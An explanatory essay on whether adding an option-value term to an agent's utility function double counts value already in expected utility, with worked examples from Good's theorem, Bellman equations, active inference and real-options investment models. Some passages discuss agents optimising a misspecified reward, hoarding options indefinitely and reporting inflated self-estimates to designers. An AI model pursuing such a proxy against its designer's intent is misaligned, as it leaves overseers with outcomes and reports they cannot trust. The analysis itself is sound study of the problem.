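# Adding option value to a utility function: when it counts the same value twice, and what the agent then does

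## How expected utility already contains the value of keeping options open

Option value is what an agent gains by being able to choose later instead of fixing its plan now. An agent is anything that chooses between courses of action, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. A traveller who pays extra for a refundable ticket gets option value, and so does a company that delays building a factory until it knows what the product will sell for.

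Decision theorists usually rank courses of action under uncertainty by their expected utility. A full calculation of expected utility accounts for what the agent will learn and what it will then do, so it already includes the benefit of choosing later. Some people nonetheless want to count option value as a separate good, in addition to the outcomes. Whether this corrects the calculation or introduces an error depends largely on whether the calculation already included that benefit.

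### Outcomes, utilities and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* starts from outcomes, which are the things an agent prefers for their own sake. What the agent can do is an act, and the facts outside its control that affect how an act turns out are states. A utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that act, and add up the results:

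EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o

In the entry's example, a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it, which has a utility of 5 in any weather. If she leaves it, her utility is 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

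The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. If the utilities were 2 for getting wet, 4 for carrying the umbrella and 8 for walking dry and free, the walker would rank the three outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which act is best. Adding an amount to only some outcomes can change it, and a bonus for open options is an addition of this kind because only some acts leave options open.

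The theory allows an agent to have many kinds of preferences, including unselfish ones. Someone can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, and the arithmetic works the same way.

### Fixed plans, policies and a worked example

Suppose the world is in one of two equally likely states, and the agent does not know which. It can take act A at once and get 8 for certain. Or it can wait and learn the state, but then it can no longer take A. After waiting, it must choose between B, which gives 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, and C, which gives 4 in either.

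| Course of action | First state (probability ½) | Second state (probability ½) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A now | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, then take B whatever the state | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait, then take C whatever the state | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait, then take B in the first state and C in the second | 10 | 4 | 7 |

A fixed plan is a course of action that the agent chooses now and follows whatever it learns later. "Wait, then take B" is a fixed plan worth 5, and "wait, then take C" is one worth 4. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, so later choices can depend on what the agent has learned. The policy in the bottom row of the table is worth 7. Option value is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the best fixed plan, so it is 7 − 5 = 2 for an agent that waits.

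That figure applies once the agent has decided to wait. An agent that hasn't decided yet should compare the total value of waiting, 7, with the 8 it gets from A, and choose A even though waiting brings a valuable option.

The option's value depends on how unsure the agent is. If the first state has probability p, B is worth 10p as a fixed plan, C is worth 4, and the policy is worth 4 + 6p. The option value is largest at p = 0.4, where both fixed plans are worth 4 and the policy is worth 6.4, a gain of 2.4. The agent still shouldn't wait, because A is worth 8. At p = 0.75 the option value is only 1, but the agent should wait, because the policy is worth 8.5. The best fixed plan after waiting is worth only 7.5, so waiting beats A only because of the option. A large option value therefore doesn't mean that the agent should wait.

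The phrase "option value" has other uses, close enough to cause trouble:

- In finance, the value of an option is the price of a contract that gives its holder the right, but no duty, to buy or sell something on agreed terms. To use the right is to exercise the option, which normally ends it.
- Economists who value public goods mean something else again. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes their option value as the gap between the most that a person would pay now for an uncertain prospect and the net benefit she can expect from it. The gap arises from aversion to risk, and it can be negative.
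- Quasi-option value is the economists' correction for a calculation that leaves out the chance to learn before an irreversible decision. The economist Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, identifies it with the value of learning on condition that the agent postpones, which in the example is again 2.

### When choosing later cannot be worse

Option value, meaning the gain from flexibility, is never negative if the agent learns for free and makes good use of what it learns. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Skyrms sets out the argument and reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of it in the 1920s.

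The proof turns on the order of two operations. An agent that chooses now first averages over everything it might learn, and then picks the act with the best average. An agent that chooses after learning picks the best act for each possible result, and only then averages. Let g(k, j) stand for what act j contributes to expected utility when the result is k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

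In the example, B contributes 5 in the first state (half of 10) and 0 in the second, while C contributes 2 in each. Picking the larger contribution in each state and then adding gives 5 + 2 = 7. Adding first gives 5 for B and 4 for C, so the larger total is 5. The left side is never smaller than the right, because an agent that learns something can still make the choice it would have made without learning it. The two sides are equal when nothing the agent could learn would change its choice. If B were worth 6 in the second state instead of 0, the agent would choose B in both states, and knowing the state would have no value to it.

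According to Skyrms, the proof assumes that learning takes away no utility, that it does not disturb the thing the agent is learning about, and that the acts available afterwards are as good as those available before. He illustrates a failure with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The running example breaks the last assumption, because an agent that waits loses A. Good's theorem therefore shows that waiting and then choosing well is better than waiting and then following a fixed plan, but it does not settle how waiting compares with A.

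The agent must also be sure that it will revise its beliefs properly and then pick the best act. Ulysses could not be sure of this as he sailed toward the sirens' island. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, he would most like to hear the song untied and then sail home, but he predicts that the song will change what he wants and that he will stay on the island for good. Sailing untied leaves him more choices than having the crew tie him to the mast, but it is the worse act because he would use the extra choice badly. The entry calls a planner "naïve" if he assumes that every path through the decision tree is open to him, and "sophisticated" if he works out what he will choose at each later point and plans around that.

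### Working backward from later choices

A sophisticated planner works backward from the last choice. In the running example, an agent that has waited and learned the state does best with B in the first state, getting 10, and with C in the second, getting 4. These are continuation values, meaning the expected utility still to come from a situation if the agent acts as well as it can from there on. The average of 10 and 4 is 7, which is the continuation value of having waited but not yet learned the state. The agent can then compare this 7 with A's 8. Traeger gives the same procedure for two-period problems in general, in which the agent finds the best second-period choice for every first-period choice and every piece of news, takes expectations, and then chooses in the first period.

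With more periods the same step repeats. The Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, states it once for all of them:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ given s, a) × V(s′) ], summed over the next situations s′

V(s) is the continuation value of situation s, where s includes what the agent knows by then. r(s, a) is the immediate payoff of act a, and P is the probability that the act leads to situation s′. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each period of delay. At γ = 0.9, waiting in the running example would be worth 6.3 instead of the undiscounted 7. The equation means that, under an optimal policy, the value of a situation equals the expected return for the best action from it, as Sutton and Barto explain in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on how programs can learn from rewards.

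The V(s′) on the right-hand side is itself a maximum over the acts available in s′, and the same is true at every later step. The present value therefore includes every later choice and the agent's freedom to make it in light of what has happened by then. If one act leaves the agent with more useful options than another, V(s′) is already higher after that act, by as much as those options improve what the agent can expect. If the agent computes V correctly, adding a separate term for option value counts that value twice.

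In an expected utility calculation, the loss from delay can offset the gain from flexibility. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1, cannot be undone, and yields either 4 or nothing with equal probability. Starting now is worth 2 − 1 = 1. An agent that waits one period learns which case holds and goes ahead only in the good one, for a net gain of 3 half the time. With a discount factor of γ, waiting is worth 1.5γ today, so it is better than starting now when γ is above two thirds. At γ = 0.6, waiting is worth only 0.9, so the agent should start at once even though the chance to learn still has some value.

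### Ends, means and added terms

The agent wants the payoff of 10 from B for its own sake, and being able to pick B after learning the state is a means of getting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* makes this distinction formal. A terminal value attaches to an outcome regardless of what follows from it, while an instrumental value depends entirely on expected consequences. In his example, a man's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and penicillin raises her chance of living from 0.3 to 0.9, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9. Penicillin isn't in the utility function. Giving it is valuable only because it makes her more likely to live, so it would lose that value if her brother came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, though he would want her to live as much as ever. Yudkowsky assigns utility to outcomes and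 expected utility to actions, and he compares turning expected utility into utility to a type error in a programming language.

Option value in the running example is instrumental by this test. It is a difference between two expected utilities, and it rose and fell with p while every payoff stayed the same. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) similarly distinguish the reward of a situation, which expresses terminal goals, from its value, which includes the rewards the agent can expect afterwards.

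Instrumental values are still useful, because the number of possible sequences of acts grows exponentially with their length and no real planner can work through them all. If open options usually lead to good results, the rule "keep your options open" saves a great deal of computing. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as this sort of shortcut, which a planner should drop in cases where the means doesn't lead to its usual results. For example, someone who wants to drive to the shop needs to get into the car, but wouldn't do so by ripping the door off with a steam shovel.

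A terminal term is a part of the utility function that counts something as good in itself. An option-value term is a terminal term that rewards the agent for the option value it holds, with a weight λ (lambda) that sets the size of the reward. The effect of adding option value depends first on the estimate it is added to. If an agent has valued waiting only as a fixed plan, its estimate is 5, and adding 2 gives the correct value of 7. If the agent's estimate is already 7, adding the same 2, with λ = 1, raises it to 9. The agent then turns down A, which is worth 8, for a policy that yields 7 on average, and so loses 1. Since this agent values waiting at 7 + 2λ, any weight above one half leads to the same mistake.

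Timing matters too. Someone who adds the term once, at a single decision, limits the damage: the agent can lose at most the amount of the bonus, which is 2λ here. A term that pays in every period while the agent holds the option has no such limit, because the payments accumulate. A position that kept an option value of 2 alive indefinitely would bring in 2λ each period, or 2λ/(1 − γ) altogether after discounting. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 that is 20, twice the best payoff in the example, and the agent collects all of it only by never exercising the option. (In the example as it stands the payments would stop once the agent knew the state, since with nothing left to learn the best policy and the best fixed plan are the same.)

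The option-value term can also be a score that the agent gains on reaching a position and loses on leaving it, as with potential-based bonuses in reinforcement learning. If the waiting position has a score of 2 and there is no discounting, the agent gains 2 when it waits and loses 2 when it takes B or C. Waiting is then worth 7 + 2 − 2 = 7, and A is again the better act.

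## The argument that adding option value counts it twice

The charge of double counting is a point about arithmetic, and it applies to any choice in which some acts leave further choices for later. For each act a, let F(a) be the expected utility of the best fixed plan that begins with a, and V(a) the expected utility of the best policy that begins with a. The option value that the agent holds after a is the difference between them, O(a) = V(a) − F(a), so

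V(a) = F(a) + O(a)

An agent that calculates expected utility in full ranks acts by V, which already includes O. If its utility function also contains an option-value term with weight λ, it ranks them by

V(a) + λO(a) = F(a) + (1 + λ)O(a)

Option value is the expected utility that the agent gains by choosing later, so its effect on outcomes justifies a weight of 1. The agent gives it a weight of 1 + λ, while the rest of the value still has a weight of 1. At λ = 1, the agent would accept a fixed plan worth almost 2 units less in exchange for 1 more unit of option value, which would leave it almost 1 unit worse off in expected utility.

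*Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 2013) works through a case with realistic costs, in which a host is deciding where to hold a party. Outdoors is worth $100 to him in sun and nothing in rain, the porch $90 and $20, and indoors $40 and $50. If he settles on the porch for now, he can pay $1 on the day for a weather report that is right nine times in ten, and another $5 to move the party. The first row of the table uses the paper's 0.7 chance of sun, and the second uses a 0.8 chance with the same costs.

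| Chance of sun | Outdoors | Porch, never moving | Porch, moving if the report favours it | Option value of the porch | Porch with the added term (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70 | 69 | 73.3 | 4.3 | 77.6 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 76 | 78.2 | 2.2 | 80.4 |

At 0.7 the porch is the right choice, and the full calculation gives that result without a separate term for option value. At 0.8 the host should commit to the garden, but adding the option value again raises the porch's value from 78.2 to 80.4, so he chooses the porch and loses $1.80 on average.

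The harm comes from adding a different amount to different acts. Chávez and Shachter measure the porch's flexibility against the best fixed plan of all, which at 0.7 is outdoors at $70, and get about $3. A host who measured every act against that same $70 and added the result would rank the acts by (1 + λ)V(a) − 70λ, which leaves their order unchanged. Chávez and Shachter similarly prove that decision theory delivers another common kind of flexibility "for free". On this definition, an act is brittle if its payoff falls, on average, far below the best that the agent could have had in hindsight. The least brittle act is always the one with the highest expected utility, because the best payoff in hindsight is the same whichever act the agent takes.

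### How much one decision can lose

The host's loss of $1.80 is smaller than the $2.20 of option value that attracted him, and this is no accident. Let a* be the best act, the one with the highest V, and let b be the act that the agent picks because it has the highest score with the added term. Then

V(b) + λO(b) ≥ V(a*) + λO(a*)

and moving the terms around gives

V(a*) − V(b) ≤ λ[O(b) − O(a*)]

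The left side is the agent's loss, which is at most λ times the difference in option value between the act it chose and the best act. The loss can come very close to that limit. If the garden had been worth $80.39, the host would still have chosen the porch and lost $2.19.

Since a* is the best act, the loss can't be negative, so b must have at least as much option value as a*. The agent therefore errs only toward flexibility. It makes no error if the best act is also the most flexible one, or if every act has the same option value.

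No positive weight improves on zero either. Suppose the agent picks b at some weight λ and c at a larger weight. Both choices can be best at their own weights only if c has at least as much option value as b. The agent still picked b over c at the smaller weight, so V(b) must be at least as high as V(c). Raising the weight therefore never lowers the agent's option value and never raises the value it can expect from the outcomes.

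This limit covers one decision, with the agent choosing well afterwards. Repeated decisions leave more room for loss. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) derives an upper limit on the loss of an agent that optimises the wrong reward in every period. The part of this limit due to the error in the reward is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Wei warns that such limits can be far above the actual loss.

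### Utilities belong to outcomes

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky compares confusing the utility of an outcome with the expected utility of an action to a type error. Both are real numbers, but so are wind speeds and temperatures, which are different kinds of quantity. This distinction is relevant to what kind of quantity option value is.

Yudkowsky illustrates the confusion with a philosopher who claims that everybody is selfish. The philosopher argues that a mother who helps her son really wants the happiness of believing that he is well. Someone objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which won't make her happy. The philosopher answers that she must have valued that choice above the others because of the importance she attached to it. Yudkowsky calls this a "TYPE ERROR" because the philosopher began with the value the mother places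 on outcomes and has switched to how she ranks her actions.

Option value is a difference between two expected utilities, so writing it into the utility function involves the same switch. As a result, the utility of a finished outcome depends on what the agent believed beforehand. In the running example with λ = 1, suppose the agent waited, found itself in the first state, took B and got 10. That history would score 12 if the agent had given the first state a probability of 0.5, 12.4 if it had given 0.4, and 11 if it had given 0.75, even though the agent received 10 in each case.

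An agent can pursue a necessary means to its goal without valuing that means for its own sake. Yudkowsky discusses the claim that an agent whose only goal is to spread its genes would starve unless it also had a terminal value for eating. He points out that nobody opens car doors all day for fear of being stuck outside the car without a terminal value for opening them. A driver opens the door to get to the shop. Similarly, an agent that cares only about outcomes will keep an option open when the chance of using it justifies what the agent gives up to keep it. A separate reward for keeping options open would lead it to keep options it has no use for.

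Engineers can put a figure on flexibility without adding it to the utility function. *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (2025) defines a "value of optionality" as the rise in expected utility when a designer has more actions to choose from at the time of the decision. This is the most the designer should pay for the wider choice. The utility function stays the same because it "defines the problem being studied and so cannot be changed".

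The type distinction still allows someone to describe an outcome as "got 10, having had two acts to choose from" and assign a utility to that whole description. This is not a type error, because no expected utility has gone into the utility function. Yudkowsky's argument works against taking a number from the planner's calculation and adding it to the agent's utility, but not against wanting to have choices.

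### The same point about information

I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on free information deals with an older case of a value that does not need a separate term in the utility function, although it seems to. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) presents Good's proof as an answer to a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, although others had raised the problem before him. Suppose a gambler is considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. She can work out the probability of a win from the fact that the champion jockey will ride, or from everything she knows about the race, including that fact. On the view Ayer was attacking, a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, so both figures are correct for the evidence they use. Ayer's challenge was to explain why she should prefer the figure based on more evidence.

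She might answer that knowledge is an end in itself, a possibility that Skyrms mentions before setting it aside. Good didn't need it. Torsell writes out in full the quantity g(k, j) from Good's proof, which is what act j contributes when the observation has result k:

g(k, j) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ given Hᵢ) × uᵢⱼ, summed over the hypotheses Hᵢ

Here Eₖ is the result and uᵢⱼ is the utility of act j if hypothesis Hᵢ is true. The formula contains probabilities and the utilities of acts but no term for the value of knowing which hypothesis is true, and the observation can still have positive value. The logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, about a person who makes a series of bets with more or less evidence.

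If an option is useful only because the agent will learn something for free before choosing, its option value equals the value of that information. Good's calculation already includes this value, so adding a bonus for knowing the answer would count it twice.

The theorem has exceptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls its conclusion "clearly false". One exception involves evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's act as evidence about the world when valuing it. Skyrms uses a version of Newcomb's problem. A psychological test has predicted whether a woman will take only a closed box, or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. The tester has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if the test predicted she would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the test is right with probability 0.6, evidential decision theory values taking the closed box alone at $600,000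 and taking both at $401,000. The tester then offers her a free look inside the closed box, and tells her that the test is just as accurate for people who get this offer. She knows that after looking she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so looking would leave her expecting $401,000, and she turns down the offer.

The double-counting argument can still hold when information is harmful. Good's theorem shows that the expected gain from free information is never negative, whereas V = F + O holds whatever the sign of O, provided that O is the difference the later choice actually makes. An agent that has calculated V in full has already counted any harm from the information. Imprecise beliefs or desires are a harder problem for the argument. *Can free evidence be bad?*, by Bradley and Steele, shows that, on plausible existing theories, Good's theorem does not extend to agents that have them,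 such as an agent that gives rain a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Such an agent may have no single expected utility for an act, and then there is no single V to divide into the value of a fixed plan and an option value.

### What the calculation has to include

The argument holds only if V comes from a complete calculation. The agent must have described the outcomes fully, allowed for its own later choices, and correctly predicted how well it will make them, and it can fail at any of these.

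**Fully described outcomes.** Chávez and Shachter distinguish "Small World" uncertainty, about events in the agent's model, from "Large World" uncertainty, about things the agent hasn't thought to include. They imagine someone ferrying missionaries across a river with cannibals on both banks. The plan allows for a broken oar and a sudden storm, but the boat springs a leak and sinks. Even a complete calculation over the events in the model would have missed the leak. More flexible plans might generally cope better with surprises.

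This is probably the most persuasive reason for giving flexibility extra weight, and Chávez and Shachter offer their measures partly as clues to how a plan will fare against events outside the model. For example, they ask how much the host would regret each location over the whole range of beliefs he might come to hold about the weather. The porch does best, with an average shortfall of about $7 against more than $12 for the garden. On his actual belief, a 0.8 chance of sun, the porch is worth $4 less if he can't move the party later. Whether that $4 buys useful protection depends on what he left out. A covered porch would be no help if half the guests fell ill, and a number computed inside the model can't tell him which surprises to expect. Chávez and Shachter themselves regard an attempt to allow for every such event as infeasible. (A description can also be incomplete because it omits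 something the agent cares about, which might be the choice itself.)

**Later choices in the model.** Wei's work directly tests this condition because he examines an added term both in agents that allow for later learning and in agents that don't. He studies active inference, a theory of behaviour in which an agent acts to minimise expected free energy. In effect, the agent maximises expected reward plus expected information gain, which measures how far it expects its beliefs to move. In the standard version, the agent compares fixed sequences of actions, as though it would never revise its beliefs while acting. Without the information term, such a planner would ignore the value of learning. Wei defines that value as the gap between the best policy and this "naive" planner's policy, and he proves that it is never negative.

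Adding the information term makes up for some of the gap, in that Wei's upper limit on the shortfall from the best policy is lower with the term than without it. This does not show that the agent always does better, and the result depends on strong assumptions. One is that every step brings an information gain of at least 2, whereas learning which of two equally likely states holds brings only about 0.69.

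A newer version, called sophisticated inference, works backward through the beliefs the agent would hold after each possible observation, so its calculation includes later learning. Wei finds that the reward part of this planner matches the optimal calculation exactly, and that the information term "breaks" the match. Such an agent may gather too much information and neglect its task, unless whoever sets its preferences makes the rewards large enough to outweigh the term. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) reports a consistent result from 2023. As the preferences become strong enough to make the information term negligible, the planner that works backward is optimal over any finite number of steps, while the planner that compares fixed sequences is in general optimal only when it looks one step ahead.

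Information gain is a rough substitute for option value because it also rewards an agent for learning things that wouldn't change its choices. In Wei's comparison, adding this term still partly corrects a calculation that leaves out later learning, but it makes a calculation that already includes that learning worse.

**A later self that chooses well.** Good's proof applies only to an agent that is sure it will learn and choose well. Skyrms describes two people who can't be sure of this. One is a "compulsive loser", who learns the truth and then picks the worst act. The other is a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain, which will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. In the running example, both would wait, take C in the first state and B in the second, and get 2 on average. The fixed plan of taking B would have given them 5, so being able to choose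 later is worth −3 to them. An agent that picks the wrong act with probability q can expect 7 − 5q from waiting, so being able to choose later is worth nothing to it once q reaches 0.4.

A planner that foresees its own mistakes will count the −3, and might give something up to have its later choice removed. An option-value term calculated from the best policy would still add 2λ for having that choice. The term would then be counting a benefit the agent was never going to get, rather than counting a real benefit twice.

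### Whether the agent is incoherent

An agent that turns down 8 for a policy worth 7 can be consistent, even though it looks irrational. It scores each act and takes the one with the highest score, so its preferences are never circular. By its own utility function, it is better off after the exchange. The formal models also allow such an agent. Wei describes a family of models that attach rewards directly to beliefs, for tasks such as exploring an area, where the main aim is to reduce uncertainty. One can similarly treat the option-value term as a reward for being in a situation, if the description of the situation includes what the agent knows and what it can still do.

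Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* helps to show what it would take to call an agent incoherent. In their setting, the agent knows exactly where each act leads, and only the final state has value. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. If staying in a state is optimal, no other state is better. Since the agent would stay in any state, its behaviour is optimal only under a utility function that ranks all final states equally. An agent that holds an option forever behaves rather like this one.

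The result depends on the agent getting no rewards before the end. Someone who can set earlier rewards freely can make any policy optimal by rewarding the agent at each step for following it, by enough to outweigh all later rewards. An option-value term added in every period is an earlier reward, so an agent that never uses its option may still be maximising its total reward. The theorem leaves out uncertainty, and its proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, so it doesn't strictly cover option value in the sense used here. Wentworth and Lorell still expect the point about earlier rewards to hold under uncertainty.

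They conclude that coherence is always relative to a utility function over some specific things. The agent that takes 7 instead of 8 fails to maximise payoffs alone but succeeds in maximising payoffs plus the bonus. Its behaviour doesn't show which standard applies, so the charge of double counting has to be about what the person who wrote the utility function was trying to express. The model by Marklund and colleagues makes the same distinction, with one reward function for what a human wants and an agent that may be pursuing something else. If a host's planning software gave up $1.80 to keep the porch available, and the host cares only about how well the party goes, then the host wrote down the wrong function, even if the software maximised it flawlessly. A host who enjoys deciding at the last minute might think the $1.80 well spent.

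## Hoarding, delay and lost outcomes: what the added term does to an agent's choices

The host in the party example loses $1.80 once, and a small weight on the added term can do only a little harm in any single decision. But if the utility function counts the term again in every period, the agent gains utility for each period in which it leaves its option unused. If the weight is high enough, the agent never uses the option.

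### How large a weight stops the agent acting

Suppose an agent holds an option that pays V whenever the agent exercises it, after which the option is gone. V never changes. For every period in which the agent keeps the option, its utility function adds λV. This is an original example, not a published model. Its bonus is a share of everything the option would pay, which is a broader quantity than option value in the strict sense. (The strict option value is zero here, since the agent has nothing to learn.)

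Exercising now is worth V. Holding the option forever brings in λV in this period, γλV in the next, γ²λV in the one after, and so on, which adds up to

λV / (1 − γ)

Holding the option forever looks worth more than V whenever λ is greater than 1 − γ, so the agent never exercises it. Here 1 − γ is the share of the payoff lost by waiting one period. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that takes V one period late loses 1% of its value, so any bonus above 1% of V more than makes up for the delay. At λ = 0.02, holding the option looks worth 2V, but the agent gets nothing from it.

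One might expect such an agent to collect the bonus for a while and then cash in. If it holds for n periods and then exercises, its total is

λV(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) + γⁿV = V[k + γⁿ(1 − k)], where k = λ/(1 − γ)

As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards zero. If k is below 1, the total falls with every period of waiting, so the best date is now. If k is above 1, the total rises with every period, so waiting longer is always better. At λ = 0.02, waiting 10 periods scores 1.10V, waiting 100 periods scores 1.63V, and never exercising scores 2V. No date between now and never is the single best one, because the agent compares a gain of λV with a loss of (1 − γ)V, and both are the same in every period.

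The change at the threshold is therefore abrupt. With γ = 0.99, an agent with a weight of 0.0099 uses its option at once, as it would with no bonus, while an agent with a weight of 0.0101 never uses it. Testing only the smaller weight would not reveal the problem.

A deadline limits the loss. If the option expires after N periods, an agent above the threshold holds it until the last moment and then exercises it, since the bonus is about to end anyway. At γ = 0.99, the delayed payoff is worth 0.90V if the deadline is 10 periods away and 0.37V if it is 100 periods away.

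A risk of losing the option also raises the threshold. If the option disappears with probability h at the end of each period, the agent multiplies what it expects from the next period by γ(1 − h) instead of γ, so it waits only if λ is greater than 1 − γ(1 − h). At γ = 0.99, a 1% risk raises the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0199. An agent with a weight of 0.02 is still just above the threshold, so it holds the option until it disappears, which takes 100 periods on average. With a 2% risk, the threshold is 0.0298 and the same agent exercises immediately. Growth in the payoff lowers the threshold because the agent loses less by waiting. If V rises by 0.5% each period, the threshold without that risk falls from 0.01 to about 0.005.

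So far the bonus has been a share of V, which is what the option really pays. An agent might instead calculate the bonus from its own estimate of what the option is worth, and that estimate already includes the bonuses it expects later. If the estimate is W, it has to satisfy

W = max(V, λW + γW)

The threshold is again λ = 1 − γ. When λ is below it, the solution is W = V and the agent exercises at once. When λ is above it, no finite W satisfies the equation, because the right-hand side is always larger than W. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.02, a program that applied the Bellman equation repeatedly would raise its estimate by 1% on each pass. The estimate would double about every 70 passes and never converge, which makes this version of the mistake easy to notice.

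### A bonus for waiting in a model of investment

In the example above, an agent without the bonus has no reason to wait, but real investors often have a reason to. A standard economic model shows how the bonus affects an agent that should sometimes wait even without it. McDonald and Siegel first examined the model in 1986, Pindyck (1990) sets it out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, and Dixit and Pindyck (1994) brought the wider theory together in their book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

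A firm can pay 1 at any time, with no way to get the money back, for a project whose value X changes at random. In Pindyck's base case, the yearly percentage changes in X have a standard deviation of 20% (a volatility of 0.2), which he regards as conservative for many projects. The firm discounts the future at 4% a year. A finished project pays out 4% of its value each year, and the firm goes without this income while it waits.

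Suppose that the firm invests when X first reaches some threshold m. The option to invest is then worth

(m − 1) × (X/m)^β

The first factor is the net gain from investing at m. The second allows for the time it may take X to reach m and for the chance that it never does. A higher m makes the first factor larger and the second smaller, and Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, similarly describe the choice as one between a larger net benefit and a later one. The best threshold is β/(β − 1), where β is the larger solution of

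½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

with σ for the volatility, r for the discount rate and δ for the payout rate. The base case gives β = 2 and a threshold of 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

If the agent also receives a steady bonus, at a yearly rate of λ times the value it assigns to the option, the last term of the equation changes from r to r − λ and the rest stays the same. This has the same effect on the solution as lowering the discount rate and the payout rate by λ each, so an agent with λ = 0.02 behaves exactly like an ordinary firm for which both rates are 2%. Pindyck's model has no such bonus, and every row after the first in the table is an original calculation from his equation. The option values are for a project now worth 1, and the last column assumes that the project's value has no average trend.

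| Weight λ | Agent invests when the project is worth | What the agent takes the option to be worth | What the option is really worth | Chance that the agent ever invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 2.22 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 2.62 | 0.341 | 0.236 | 38% |
| 0.03 | 3.73 | 0.452 | 0.196 | 27% |
| 0.035 | 5.83 | 0.575 | 0.142 | 17% |
| 0.04 | never | 1.000 | 0 | 0% |

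The real worth in the fourth column is calculated using the formula for an arbitrary threshold m, with β = 2, because the bonus affects the timing of the agent's investment but not how the project behaves. McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, uses the same formula to calculate what firms lose by following rough rules about when to invest.

The agent stops investing altogether when λ reaches the payout rate, 0.04, whatever the volatility. The agent loses the payout by waiting, just as it lost 1 − γ in the simpler example, and a bonus of the same size cancels that loss. When λ is above 0.04, the option no longer has a finite value to the agent.

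### Why the damage is slight at first and then total

The agent loses only about 1% of the option's value at a weight of 0.01 and about 6% at a weight of 0.02. Near the best threshold, the extra gain from waiting for a higher value almost exactly offsets the loss from getting it later, so a small error in the threshold has very little effect.

McDonald has figures for how wide this safe region is. One of his cases uses different rates and a higher volatility, but it happens to have the same best threshold of 2 and the same option worth of 0.25. In that case any threshold between 1.52 and 2.92 preserves at least 90% of the option's worth, anything from 1.33 to 4.00 preserves 75%, and anything from 1.17 to 6.83 preserves half. There is much more room above 2 than below it. McDonald concludes that waiting too long is usually a cheaper mistake than investing too soon, and the worst rule he considers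 is to invest as soon as the project is worth its cost. Since the bonus makes an agent wait too long, its errors are at first of the cheaper kind. (He also warns that the ranges would be narrower if the project's cash flows tended to return to a normal level.)

The threshold, however, rises faster and faster with the weight, λ. The agent's incentive to invest is the payout it misses by waiting minus the bonus it collects, or 0.04 − λ. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces that incentive by a third, while the smaller step from 0.03 to 0.035 halves it. At a weight of 0.036 the agent still keeps about half of the option's real worth, but at 0.04 it keeps none. The loss at 0.01 is only 1%, so scaling it up linearly to 4%, or even quadratically to 16%, would badly underestimate the loss at 0.04.

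The agent's own estimate moves in the opposite direction. At λ = 0.04, the agent values the option at 1.000, as much as the project itself, even though it would have to pay 1 to get the project and never will. A designer who judged the agent by its own estimates would think it improved with each row of the table.

### Which option value the bonus rewards

The table depends on how "option value" is defined. Its bonus is a share of the option's whole worth, including what the agent could have gained by investing immediately. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) shows that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is narrower and matches what finance calls time value, the amount by which an option's worth exceeds what its holder would get by exercising it now or never. Time value is zero once immediate exercise is the right choice.

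This makes a large difference even in a single decision. In Pindyck's example, a factory will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. The discount rate is 10%. If the factory costs $620, building it now is worth $480 and waiting a year to see the price is worth about $468, so the firm should build now. The time value is zero, so adding it to the value of waiting changes nothing. But quasi-option value can be positive even when acting now is best, as Traeger points out, and here it is about $32. Adding it again raises the value of waiting to $500, which is more than $480, so the firm delays when it should build.

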